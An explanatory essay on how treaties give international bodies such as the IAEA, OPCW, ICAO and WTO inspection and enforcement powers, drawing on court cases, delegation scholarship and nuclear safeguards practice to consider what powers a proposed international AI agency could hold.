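# How treaties give international bodies powers of inspection and enforcement, and what limits an AI agency would face

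## What it means for a state to give an international body power over it

International organisations are bodies that states create by agreement, usually to do work that no state can do well alone. Some of them have powers inside countries. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) enter nuclear plants to check that no material has gone into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends teams into chemical factories, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits the national authorities that oversee airline safety. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a member that wins a dispute can get permission to retaliate against the loser. Each of these powers comes from a treaty, which is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, and from the consent of the states that joined it.

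### Sovereignty, consent and the duty to keep treaties

Sovereignty is a state's legal authority over its territory and its freedom from obligations it has not accepted. Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, divides it into four properties: authority to govern, supremacy of that authority at home, independence from outsiders, and a tie to a territory. Other lawyers doubt that any list can settle what sovereignty means. Sarooshi (2004), in *The Essentially Contested Nature of the Concept of Sovereignty*, argues that disputes about sovereignty are about which powers belong to government, who should use them and how, and that people carry these disputes into international organisations.

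Inspection affects both a state's independence and its territory. A foreign official has no right to enter a factory unless the state allows it, which it usually does by treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. States normally consent by ratifying, a formal step whose requirements each country sets for itself. The state must then do what it promised, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers on International Organizations* (Sarooshi, 2003) quotes a passage in which the International Court of Justice traces this rule to good faith.

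If sovereignty includes freedom from outside control, a state that binds itself seems to give up some of its sovereignty. The classic answer to this puzzle comes from the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), a judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, which sat at The Hague between the world wars.

The *Wimbledon*, an English steamship chartered by a French company, reached Germany's Kiel Canal on 21 March 1921 with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. The canal's traffic director turned the ship away because Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, and its neutrality orders of July 1920 prohibited the transit of arms to either side. But Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles, the peace treaty of 1919, obliged Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. The *Wimbledon*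 waited eleven days and then took the longer route past Denmark. Britain, France, Italy and Japan brought a claim against Germany.

Germany's lawyers made two arguments that a state could equally make against an inspection clause. The first was that any limit on sovereignty must be read as narrowly as possible. The judges accepted this where a clause leaves room for doubt, but held that a narrow reading could not defeat plain words. The second was that a state's right to act as a neutral is so essential to its sovereignty that Germany could not have renounced it in advance. The judges rejected this, reasoning that a treaty does restrict how a state uses its sovereign rights, but that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty." They also held that Germany's own neutrality orders could not override the treaty. The court ordered Germany to pay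 140,749 francs and 35 centimes, with interest at six per cent. Three of the twelve judges dissented.

For anyone drafting an access clause, the judges' first argument implies that a state must admit inspectors if the clause plainly says so, even when the state finds it inconvenient, but that a vague clause gives the state room to keep them out.

The principle has lasted. The United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952), written for the UN's International Law Commission, relied on the same sentence and added the converse, that protected states, which had handed their foreign relations to another state, usually could not make their own treaties. A state's capacity to bind itself goes with its independence. *Wimbledon* is still an awkward basis for a theory of free consent, because the victors of the First World War had dictated the treaty to Germany, a point the judges did not discuss.

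### Four functions that people run together

The case also shows that a court can have the power to rule against a state without the power to make it pay. The judges could find Germany in breach and set the sum it owed. They declined to set a higher rate of interest in case Germany failed to pay, because the Court "neither can nor should contemplate such a contingency."

Talk of an international body's "powers" tends to blur differences of this kind. Four functions need separating:

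- **Setting rules** means writing or changing the obligations themselves, from the text of a treaty down to its technical annexes.
- **Gathering facts** ranges from collecting reports that governments write about themselves to sending inspectors to a site.
- **Finding a breach** is a judgement that the facts amount to a violation.
- **Imposing a cost** means making the violation expensive, through lost votes or benefits, trade measures or sanctions.

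*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) uses a finer scheme of eight types of authority, including legislative, regulatory and adjudicative authority, research and advice, and the power to pass authority on to others. It groups monitoring and enforcement together because both aim to make states comply. Its examples show why a drafter should separate them. Most human rights monitoring bodies receive reports from governments and can do little beyond mobilising peer pressure, whereas the UN Security Council can order economic sanctions or authorise military force. Even among monitoring bodies, some may only collect and circulate information, while others may declare whether a state is complying.

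| Body | Sets rules | Gathers facts | Finds a breach | Imposes a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | In part: its board can amend some technical annexes | Yes: inspects nuclear sites | Yes: its board, made up of member states | Very little: can withdraw its own assistance and report the state to the Security Council |
| OPCW | In part: its members adopt guidelines and procedures | Yes: inspects chemical sites | Yes: its member-state organs | Some: can suspend a state's treaty rights, recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the UN |
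| ICAO | Yes: adopts standards, though a state may give notice that it differs | Yes: audits national aviation authorities | In part: reports shortcomings against its standards | Very little: relies mainly on publicity |
| WTO | Members negotiate the rules and decide by consensus | No site inspection: governments supply the information | Yes: dispute panels, with a right of appeal | Authorises the winning state to retaliate |

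The WTO has the sharpest penalty of the four, but it has no inspectors to send into a factory or a farm, and it does not apply the penalty itself. Guzman and Landsidle (2008) point out in *The Myth of International Delegation* that only the complaining state may impose the trade sanctions, and only up to the value of the harm it suffered. The IAEA has inspectors who work inside nuclear plants, but it cannot impose economic sanctions on a state that cheats. It can report the state to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

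An "IAEA" for some new field would have strong powers to gather facts but would leave penalties to another body. A "WTO" would mean strong penalties, but only when a member is willing to complain and able to assemble the evidence.

### What counts as delegation

Two states can agree to cut a tariff or extradite criminals without giving an international body power over them. Bradley and Kelley distinguish such commitments from delegations, in which two or more states grant an international body authority to make decisions or take actions. The UN convention on the rights of migrant workers contains both. Its first 71 articles are commitments, and the articles that follow set up a committee whose authority states can accept at different levels.

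The definition is deliberately wide. It includes bodies that can only give advice, because Bradley and Kelley treat legal force as a matter of degree. It also includes grants of power to groups of states, which other scholars call "pooling" and treat separately. That distinction is central to Hooghe and Marks (2014), *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*. In their account, states delegate to agents, such as a permanent staff, to make cooperation less burdensome, whereas pooling authority in a collective body raises the question of whether each state keeps its veto.

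States have been more willing to let international officials inspect them than to let those officials judge whether they have complied. At the OPCW, for example, hired staff in the Technical Secretariat carry out inspections, but an Executive Council of member states decides whether the facts show non-compliance, and the full conference of members chooses the remedy.

Guzman and Landsidle object that this definition is so broad that it covers almost anything. Under it, they say, states that attend the Olympics have delegated the award of medals to the International Olympic Committee. They also question how states can delegate a power they never had. Bradley and Kelley count such cases as delegation. An international court, for example, settles disputes that no single state could settle, using authority the states create together. This second objection is weaker for inspection, since every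 state already has the right to decide who enters its territory.

Grants of power also differ in how much the state keeps. Sarooshi (2007), in *International Organizations and Their Exercise of Sovereign Powers*, sorts them into agency relationships, delegations of authority and full transfers of power. Sarooshi observes that courts and commentators use "ceding", "transfer", "delegation" and "authorization" interchangeably, which obscures legal differences.

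A state keeps the most control when the organisation acts as its agent. The organisation then acts for the state, with its consent and under its control. It can change the state's legal relations with others and must put the state's interests first. The state can revoke the arrangement, and may be responsible for what the organisation does. In a delegation, broadly, the organisation uses the power on its own judgement and the state no longer directs it case by case. In a full transfer, the state no longer makes the decision at all. Members of the European Union, for example, no longer set their own customs tariffs.

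An inspectorate cannot sensibly be the agent, in this sense, of the state it inspects. If the government that owns a reactor could instruct the inspectors, no one else could rely on their report. Inspection power fits the middle category better, because the state admits the inspectors and agrees the limits of their access but does not control what they conclude.

The limits on a power can also depend on where it comes from. In the Dayton agreement of 1995, which ended the war in Bosnia, the parties invited the Security Council to authorise a military force to implement the peace. The Council did so under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind states without their specific consent. Russia's representative then argued that the force could do only what the Bosnian sides had agreed to. Sarooshi thinks this was legally wrong because the Council was using a power it already held under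 the Charter, which the parties' terms could not limit. If the parties themselves had conferred the power, they could arguably have attached conditions to it.

### Whether delegation costs a state its sovereignty

From the 1990s, a group of American legal scholars, whom critics named the "New Sovereigntists", argued that international law was moving authority from domestic lawmakers to distant and unaccountable officials. Two replies appeared in 2008, one by Hathaway and one by Guzman and Landsidle. They differ mainly in the reassurance they offer. They are often treated as opposed, although Guzman and Landsidle cite Hathaway with approval.

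Hathaway's argument rests on consent. A state grants authority through an agreement it was free to refuse, and in nearly all cases it can take that authority back, so it stays under the body's control only as long as it agrees to. Delegation is therefore one way a state exercises its own authority, often to achieve what it could not achieve alone.

Hathaway names four worries that this does not resolve: who within the state consents, what happens when preferences change, what happens when the body exceeds the powers it was first given, and whether unequal power produced the consent. On the first, the United States Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote and the House of Representatives has no part in it, so a president and a group of senators might use a treaty to bypass the ordinary legislative process. Governments facing many domestic veto-holders are also more likely to seek agreements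 with the International Monetary Fund that "force" policy changes on them. For the American case, Hathaway proposes making more agreements by a majority vote of both houses.

The argument from exit is weaker than the argument from consent, because a legal right to leave is worth less when leaving would hurt the state. A member that leaves the WTO, for example, loses the trading terms it joined to get. Inspection treaties have the opposite problem. If leaving is easy, a state can withdraw just as inspectors are close to finding a violation.

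Guzman and Landsidle find almost no grant of power to an international body that would trouble a defender of sovereignty, apart from those to the European Union and the Security Council. They use Bradley and Kelley's wide definition, to avoid the charge that a narrow one produced their result, and go through the examples that alarm critics. The International Labour Organization cannot bind its members to labour standards they have not ratified. WTO members do not use the organization's formal voting rules. When Guzman and Landsidle wrote, only 65 of the 192 UN members, about a third, accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, down from 60 per cent in 1950.

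*When, What, and Why Do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos 2008) seems to contradict Guzman and Landsidle. It draws on the UN's treaty collection and finds that almost half of all international agreements delegate something, most often the settling of disputes. Guzman and Landsidle reply that the same data, which cover nearly a hundred agreements, contain no case of states letting a third party make new rules. The two findings are compatible, because states often delegate but very rarely delegate the power to legislate.

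Inspection is hard to classify in this count. Guzman and Landsidle concede that the right to inspect under the chemical weapons treaty is "a real delegation", but call it very limited because, they argue, the only risk is an inspection that promotes compliance with rules the state has accepted. This overlooks another risk. A visit can expose trade or military secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, and a government may fear that more than an adverse finding.

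Their reassurance also applies only to delegations states have already made. If those are harmless because they are small, that doesn't show a large new one would be harmless too, and large ones may be rare because states often refuse them. Anyone proposing an intrusive agency has to rely on Hathaway's argument instead, and show that the states concerned would gain enough to consent and to stay.

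That question now arises for artificial intelligence. The review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new bodies and reports support for creating one among government representatives and leading AI companies. China formally proposed an organisation in July 2025. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang proposes a treaty-based body with authority to monitor compliance with binding safety standards and a facility for evaluating frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time.

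## Choosing the treaty form that grants the power

The kind of document in which a state agrees to inspection affects how much it has agreed to. A clause in an organisation's charter binds every member alike but is hard to change. A separate contract with each state can fit local conditions but gives each state a chance to stall. Most working regimes combine several of the five forms below, and the IAEA has used four.

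| Form | How a state consents | How fast the power can grow | How a state can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power in the founding charter | By joining the organisation | Slowly, by amendment | By staying out, or by never triggering the clause |
| General duty plus a separate agreement | Twice: to the treaty, then to its own agreement | State by state, as each agreement changes | By delaying the agreement |
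| Optional protocol | By a further, voluntary ratification | Quickly among willing states, not at all among the rest | By not joining, which breaches nothing |
| Package accepted whole | Once, for everything | Slowly, but it starts at full strength | Only by staying out or leaving |
| Benefit conditional on inspection | By asking for the benefit | As demand for the benefit grows | By doing without, or finding another supplier |

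Opt-out standards, which bind a state unless it gives notice that it will depart from them, can speed up growth under any of these treaty forms. A Security Council decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bypasses all of these forms.

### What speaks for and against each form

A charter gives every member the same text, and no member can keep its seat while dropping the inspection clause. But a charter power can give an agency little access on its own. Article III of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, lets the agency apply safeguards to materials and facilities that it supplies or supervises, and to activities that states ask it to check (reprinted in a collection of safeguards documents from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). A government that joins and asks for nothing has therefore not opened its own plants to inspection. Charters also change slowly.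 The IAEA's own edition of the Statute lists three amendments, which took effect in 1963, 1973 and 1989, and all three concerned the article on the Board of Governors rather than inspection.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 added the missing obligation. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards on terms that it negotiates with the IAEA in a separate agreement, according to a safeguards agreement on the contracts website Law Insider. This form lets negotiators settle the principle first and the technical details later, but it also allows a delay between joining the treaty and agreeing to the safeguards terms. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and had no such agreement in force until 1992. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists only four states without an agreement in force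 at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan.

An optional protocol suits an existing regime that has proved too weak, because willing states can start without waiting for the others. The main example is the Additional Protocol, which widens the IAEA's access beyond declared material. According to the IAEA (2025), 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had also brought the protocol into force by 30 June 2025. The other 47 kept the narrower access without breaking any rule. The drawback is that joining is voluntary, and a government with something to hide has the most reason to decline.

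Drafters who leave inspection to a later instrument are counting on the politics to improve, and sometimes that instrument is never adopted. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal process for inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, reports that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose proprietary information. While bound by the convention, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that came to light only through defectors.

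A package treaty requires states to accept all its obligations together. A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention accepts both routine and challenge inspections, and it cannot refuse a challenge inspection, which can begin within 12 hours of notification. Similarly, governments that wanted the market access in the 1994 WTO agreements had to accept the WTO's dispute system. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, so its demands did not frighten states away, but one treaty is little evidence that other demanding packages would not.

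*Signed but Not Sealed* (2026), by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, examines the gap between the number of states that sign arms control treaties and the number that ratify them, using a database of 128 agreements. It found no statistically significant link between the size of this gap and the intrusiveness of a treaty's verification. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. The Arms Trade Treaty, which sends no inspectors, had the largest gap in absolute numbers, at 33 states in the database (25 in more recent UN records). The researchers suspect that the gaps stem instead from domestic politics, including the United States Senate's two-thirds rule.

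This is mildly encouraging for anyone drafting a package, but it isn't conclusive. The study measured intrusiveness by counting verification mechanisms, so a treaty with several mild ones would score higher than a treaty with a single severe one. It also covers only texts that governments had already agreed to negotiate, and negotiators may have removed clauses that would have driven states away before anyone signed.

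A treaty can also make inspection a condition of receiving a benefit, but this works only if the state wants the benefit. The IAEA began this way. When the agency supplies material for a project, Article XII of its Statute (as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974) gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" needed to account for that material. They may also speak to anyone whose job involves the material. A state accepts these broad powers by taking the supply.

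A state that accepts inspection in return for a benefit will consent for about as long as the benefit lasts. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers (the JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive IAEA monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept complying at first, then cut back as the pressure grew. They suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications of the technology. That might appeal to states without an AI industry, but states with leading laboratories would need the offer much less, and inspectors would most want to see those laboratories.

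If states will agree to a package that makes inspection a condition of joining, drafters should probably choose it and use benefits to make joining attractive. An optional protocol is the fallback when an indispensable state will accept the treaty but not inspection.

### What a body may do beyond its text

Whichever form the drafter picks, the staff will eventually want to do something the text doesn't mention, and somebody will object. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has worked out the rules for such cases in advisory opinions, which do not bind states but which lawyers treat as authoritative.

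The starting point is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). After attacks on UN staff, including the 1948 murder of the mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem, the General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could claim compensation from a responsible government. The UN Charter did not cover this.

The judges reasoned that states had given the UN tasks, organs and a right to their assistance, and that it could not do this work without legal personality, meaning the capacity to hold rights and duties of its own. But the UN was not a state and did not have all of a state's rights. Its rights depended on the work it was set up to do. The judges identified that work from what its founding documents stated or implied and from its later practice. The UN could claim for its own losses, because it could hardly function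 if fifty-eight or more foreign ministries had to act together every time.

Claims for the victim's losses were harder to justify, since a person's own state normally brings them. The judges held that the UN also has powers that its Charter confers "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties." The UN sends agents on dangerous missions, and an agent who had to rely on a home government for protection might not act independently of it, so the power to claim on the agent's behalf was essential.

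*Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth* (1949) found no implied power for this purpose. It proposed a stricter test, quoted in *The doctrine of implied powers of international organizations*, under which an implied power must be necessary for exercising a power that the text expressly grants. The majority required only that an implied power be necessary for the organisation's duties. Duties are usually broader than express powers, so the majority's test lets an organisation infer more powers.

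Thirteen years later the court made it harder to challenge what an organisation does. Some members had refused to pay for UN forces in the Middle East and the Congo. One argument against paying was that only the Security Council could deal with such operations. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, the International Court of Justice (1962) held that the costs were expenses of the organisation, which the General Assembly could divide among the members. The court presumed that the UN has the power to take an action if it appears appropriate for one of the UN's stated purposes. It reasoned partly that each UN organ must decide, at least at first, how far its own authority extends, because the states that drafted the Charter had declined to give the court the final word on the Charter's meaning.

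Under the 1962 opinion, the General Assembly can set up bodies to investigate, observe and supervise, but how it uses them "depends on the consent of the State or States concerned." The Middle East force entered Egypt with the Egyptian government's agreement. The UN Secretary-General had advised that the Assembly could not station the force in a country without that government's agreement, and that only the Security Council, acting under Chapter VII, might go further. An international body can therefore have full authority to create an inspectorate but no right to send it into a country that has not consented.

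### The limit: organisations have special purposes

A further limit is that a UN agency may request an opinion from the International Court of Justice only on questions "within the scope of [its] activities." The World Health Organization (WHO) asked the court whether a state's use of nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges held that this question fell outside the scope of the WHO's activities and declined to answer.

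The judges found that none of the 22 functions listed in the WHO's constitution concerned the legality of a hazardous activity. The WHO could study how nuclear weapons harm people and prepare to treat the injured, but this work would be the same whether or not the attack was lawful. The WHO had argued that prevention is the only adequate response to nuclear war, and that prevention requires clarity about the law. The judges replied that the WHO may take only preventive steps that fall within its functions.

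The judges based this conclusion on what they called the "principle of speciality". Unlike states, international organisations do not have general competence. Their members give them powers to serve particular common interests, and those interests limit the powers. The judges accepted that implied powers exist but found that nothing in the constitution necessarily implied this one. They also considered the UN system as a whole, in which the use of force and the regulation of armaments are matters for the UN itself, not its specialised agencies. The court did answer a similar question from the General Assembly.

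A majority vote could not give the WHO a power that its constitution did not grant. The WHO's assembly had followed its procedures correctly, but the International Court of Justice treated that as a separate question from whether the assembly had the legal power to act. The disputed resolution also could not count as evidence that members had come to read the constitution more broadly, since some of them had opposed it.

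### Could an AI standards body enter a data centre?

Suppose states create a body to develop and promote safety standards for advanced AI. Its charter lets it take "all necessary action" towards that goal but does not mention entry to buildings. Some years later, its staff want to enter a data centre, which houses the computers companies use to train and run AI models, to check whether the owner follows the standards.

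The staff could argue that safety is clearly within the body's field, whereas weapons law was outside the WHO's, and that a standard nobody checks may achieve little. They could also rely on the presumption of 1962. If the charter required members to assist the body, as the UN Charter does, they could add that the International Court of Justice gave that duty great weight in 1949.

The argument fails because entry, though helpful, is not necessary for writing and promoting standards. A body can do that work using published research, company reports and tests that governments run. The case is weaker still under Hackworth's test, because there is no express power to verify anything. The catch-all clause adds little, because the WHO's constitution had one too and the WHO's request still failed.

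If the charter gave the body a stronger mandate, such as to "verify compliance", it would imply a power to gather facts. The body could probably hire inspectors, write procedures for them and sign access agreements with willing states, but it still could not enter over a state's objection. The power that the court implied in 1949 allowed the UN to pursue a state for breaking a duty the state already owed. A right of entry would create a new duty and reduce the state's control over its territory. After *Wimbledon*, even a doubtful clause granting entry would be read narrowly, and this charter has no such clause.

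If members admitted inspectors for years without objecting, a court could treat that practice as agreement that the charter allows inspections. A state with large AI companies could prevent this by objecting early and repeatedly. Military data centres would be harder to inspect, at least for a specialised UN agency, because the 1996 opinion places armaments outside such agencies' remit.

None of the three opinions concerned an inspector seeking to enter a factory, so it is somewhat uncertain how judges would decide such a case. Drafters have no reason to leave the question to judges, because they can include a short article that expressly names the places, records and people open to inspectors. If states refuse to accept that article, they have not agreed to the inspections.

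### Who should do the inspecting

The article also has to name the inspectors. The parties can inspect each other, create a new body, or give the work to an existing one.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set up extensive mutual inspection. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Rivals have strong reason to inspect each other carefully, and each can respond to a refusal by refusing inspections itself. But mutual inspection depends on relations between the two sides. Russia halted inspections under New START, a later nuclear arms treaty, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States then revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

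A body created for the treaty, such as the OPCW, belongs to no single rival, so it is harder for a state to dismiss its findings as hostile. But members must pay for it, staff it and agree on who runs it. An existing body already has staff, but under the speciality principle a treaty alone cannot give it a job that its own charter does not cover. The IAEA could take on NPT inspections because its Statute allows it to apply safeguards to other arrangements when the parties ask.

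Researchers have begun to count how often states choose each option. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817, built at Uppsala University in Sweden. In April 2026 the centre held a two-day research sprint on what AI governance might learn from these records. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, one of the teams at the sprint, analyses 99 verified compliance mechanisms (separate provisions for checking) in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It sorts the mechanisms by who inspects and compares two-party treaties with those that have more parties.

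In bilateral treaties the parties almost always inspected each other. Institutions did the inspecting in 4.9 per cent of bilateral cases, compared with 47.4 per cent of multilateral ones. The team thinks this is because two states can manage mutual inspection, but hundreds of such arrangements are hard to coordinate. The chemical weapons treaty, for example, has 193 members, which makes 18,528 possible pairs. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. The team concludes that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate.

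*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same data and gives more of the raw counts. In 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, the parties inspected each other. They also did so in 53 per cent of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty carried out inspections in 26 per cent and an outside body in 21 per cent. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, lets certain parties send their own observers to one another's stations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues speak of "strong historical precedent" for institutional inspectors in a multilateral treaty. The figures show a precedent but not a norm, since institutions carried out inspections in slightly under half of the multilateral mechanisms.

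The bilateral contrast is large enough that some miscoding would not erase it, but its meaning is less certain. The percentages count mechanisms, not treaties, so one long agreement with many provisions counts more than several short ones, and provisions drafted together are not independent evidence. The effective sample size is closer to the number of treaties, which the two teams put at 33 and 31. Bilateral treaties also differ from the others in more than the number of parties. The best-known ones in this group are between a single pair of nuclear rivals, whose treaty practices may reflect their rivalry as much as the fact that there were only two parties.

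The more detailed results are less reliable. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which suggests that states want a neutral inspector when one of them is under suspicion. Reclassifying two cases would lower the share from 69 to 54 per cent. The sample also omits treaties with no verification. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), in another analysis of the database, reports that 40 per cent of regulated weapons have no oversight. The 99 mechanisms can therefore show who states chose as inspectors once they had agreed to checks, but not how likely states are to agree or which inspectors caught more cheating.

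How much access inspectors get is a separate question from who inspects. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of checks, how far inspectors could go and whether a state could delay them. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START and the INF Treaty, all between Washington and Moscow. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so small differences mean little, but they conclude that multilateral settings produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. The JCPOA complicates that conclusion, because it had several parties and used IAEA inspectors but still had the fourth-highest score, 48.82. This suggests that a small group of states can use an existing inspectorate and get access nearly as deep as the two superpowers gave each other.

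## Writing rules for routine inspection: nuclear safeguards

Most IAEA inspections are routine checks of declared sites, which are planned and need no accusation. The rules are long because states had to settle which rooms an inspector may enter, how often, with how much warning, and what happens if the figures do not match. States agreed on these rules in stages between 1957 and 1997, and each stage widened inspectors' access.

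### How the access grew

The IAEA's 1957 Statute gives inspectors a broad right of access, but only to what the agency supplies or supervises and what states ask it to check. The agency must work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". The text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR, East Germany's law gazette, also requires the agency to consult a state before designating inspectors to go there.

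During the 1960s the agency wrote standard terms for such requests, known to diplomats by their document number, INFCIRC/66. The 1968 revision appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). A state that signs on these terms accepts checks on "specified facilities or materials", as a later IAEA paper puts it, so inspectors can check one reactor without ever entering the one next to it. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, still have agreements of this type.

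For almost every other country, Article III of the NPT replaced this choice of sites with a duty covering the whole country. Each non-nuclear-weapon state accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory or under its control. Source material is mainly natural uranium and thorium, while special fissionable material includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Inspectors may check only that nobody has diverted the material to nuclear explosives.

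The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model agreement better known as INFCIRC/153, sets out the procedures. National agreements follow it closely, including Iran's (IAEA, 1974), which has been in force since 15 May 1974. The model's second paragraph gives the agency a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards cover all the material, which includes material that a state has failed to declare. For two decades, however, inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites.

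Iraq exposed the weakness of that practice. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working with a UN commission uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme. Annual inspections of Iraq's declared facilities had left it virtually undetected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Some of the secret work took place at the Tuwaitha research centre, which inspectors visited regularly, in buildings they did not routinely inspect.

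The agency then sorted the possible remedies by whether they needed new consent. Its existing agreements already allowed satellite imagery, earlier delivery of design information, and environmental sampling, in which inspectors swab surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. But the IAEA concluded that it needed more legal authority to get information about, and access to, every part of a country's fuel cycle, from mines to waste. The 1997 model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) gave it that authority in states willing to sign. Anyone trying to repair a weak inspection regime could start the same way, because part of the problem may be that inspectors are not using a power they already have.

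Under the protocol, inspectors can go at short notice to all buildings on a nuclear site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). That would have covered the other buildings at Tuwaitha. At undeclared places, inspectors have the right to take environmental samples to resolve "a question relating to the correctness or completeness" of what the state has declared, as Iran Watch's *Is the Additional Protocol Sufficient to Verify Iran’s Nuclear Program?* explains. The snap visits to undeclared places that news reports often mention are therefore allowed only within limits. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency "at adjacent locations or through other means".

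Even with these qualifications, the protocol matters a great deal. *Is the Additional Protocol ‘Optional’?* (2011), by VERTIC, a London research group that specialises in verification, concludes that the agency is substantially less able to detect undeclared work without the protocol.

### How inspectors check a country's material

Safeguards under INFCIRC/153 aim for the "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and for deterrence through the risk of early detection. Inspectors mainly check nuclear material against records rather than search for hidden material.

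The first step in safeguards is for the state to send the agency a report declaring all the nuclear material its agreement covers. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state also supplies design information for each facility, including its layout, its capacity and the route material takes through it. Inspectors may visit to check that the facility matches the description.

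The state and the agency then divide facilities into material balance areas, which are zones where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. The state runs its own national accounting system, keeps the records for at least five years, and reports changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened. From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory, and the agency compares it with the books:

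*material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + material in − material out) − closing inventory*

At an honestly run plant, the result should be near zero but is rarely exactly zero, because instruments have errors and some material sticks in pipes and filters.

Seals and cameras save inspectors much of the work of measuring everything again at each visit. An intact seal on a container is good evidence that nobody has opened it since the last measurement, and a camera can record anyone who moves it in the meantime. Inspectors call the result continuity of knowledge. But the agency may fix its own seals or install its own equipment only if the state has agreed to this in the Subsidiary Arrangements, a technical document that the agency negotiates with each state.

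During a visit, inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, measure material independently, test the plant's instruments and obtain duplicate samples for analysis. They can choose which items to check at random, so an operator who has emptied some containers cannot steer inspectors towards the full ones.

In the last step, evaluation, the agency calculates how much material is unaccounted for in each balance area and how accurate that figure is, and gives its conclusions to the state. Where the Additional Protocol applies, analysts can also compare the state's wider declaration with satellite images, trade information and environmental samples. Accounting can show that declared material is still there, but only this broader comparison gives much assurance that the state has no undeclared material.

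### A worked example

The IAEA has set figures for both significant quantities and detection times. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, after allowing for losses in manufacture. The detection time depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
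|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20 per cent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Iran's most sensitive stock, for example, is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If all of it is at 60 per cent, it contains 440.9 × 0.6 = 264.5 kilograms of uranium-235. A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the stock holds 10.6 significant quantities. This fits the warning by Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that the stock could be enough for as many as 10 bombs. One significant quantity is 25 ÷ 0.6 = 41.7 kilograms of this uranium, less than a tenth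 of the total.

Suppose a state keeps such a stock in one store, and nothing has arrived or left since the last inventory. The books show 440.9 kilograms, but inspectors find only 399.2. The missing 41.7 kilograms could make one weapon. The agency's guidelines call for checking this kind of material every month. Even an equally accurate yearly check could find the loss many months after the state had built a weapon with it.

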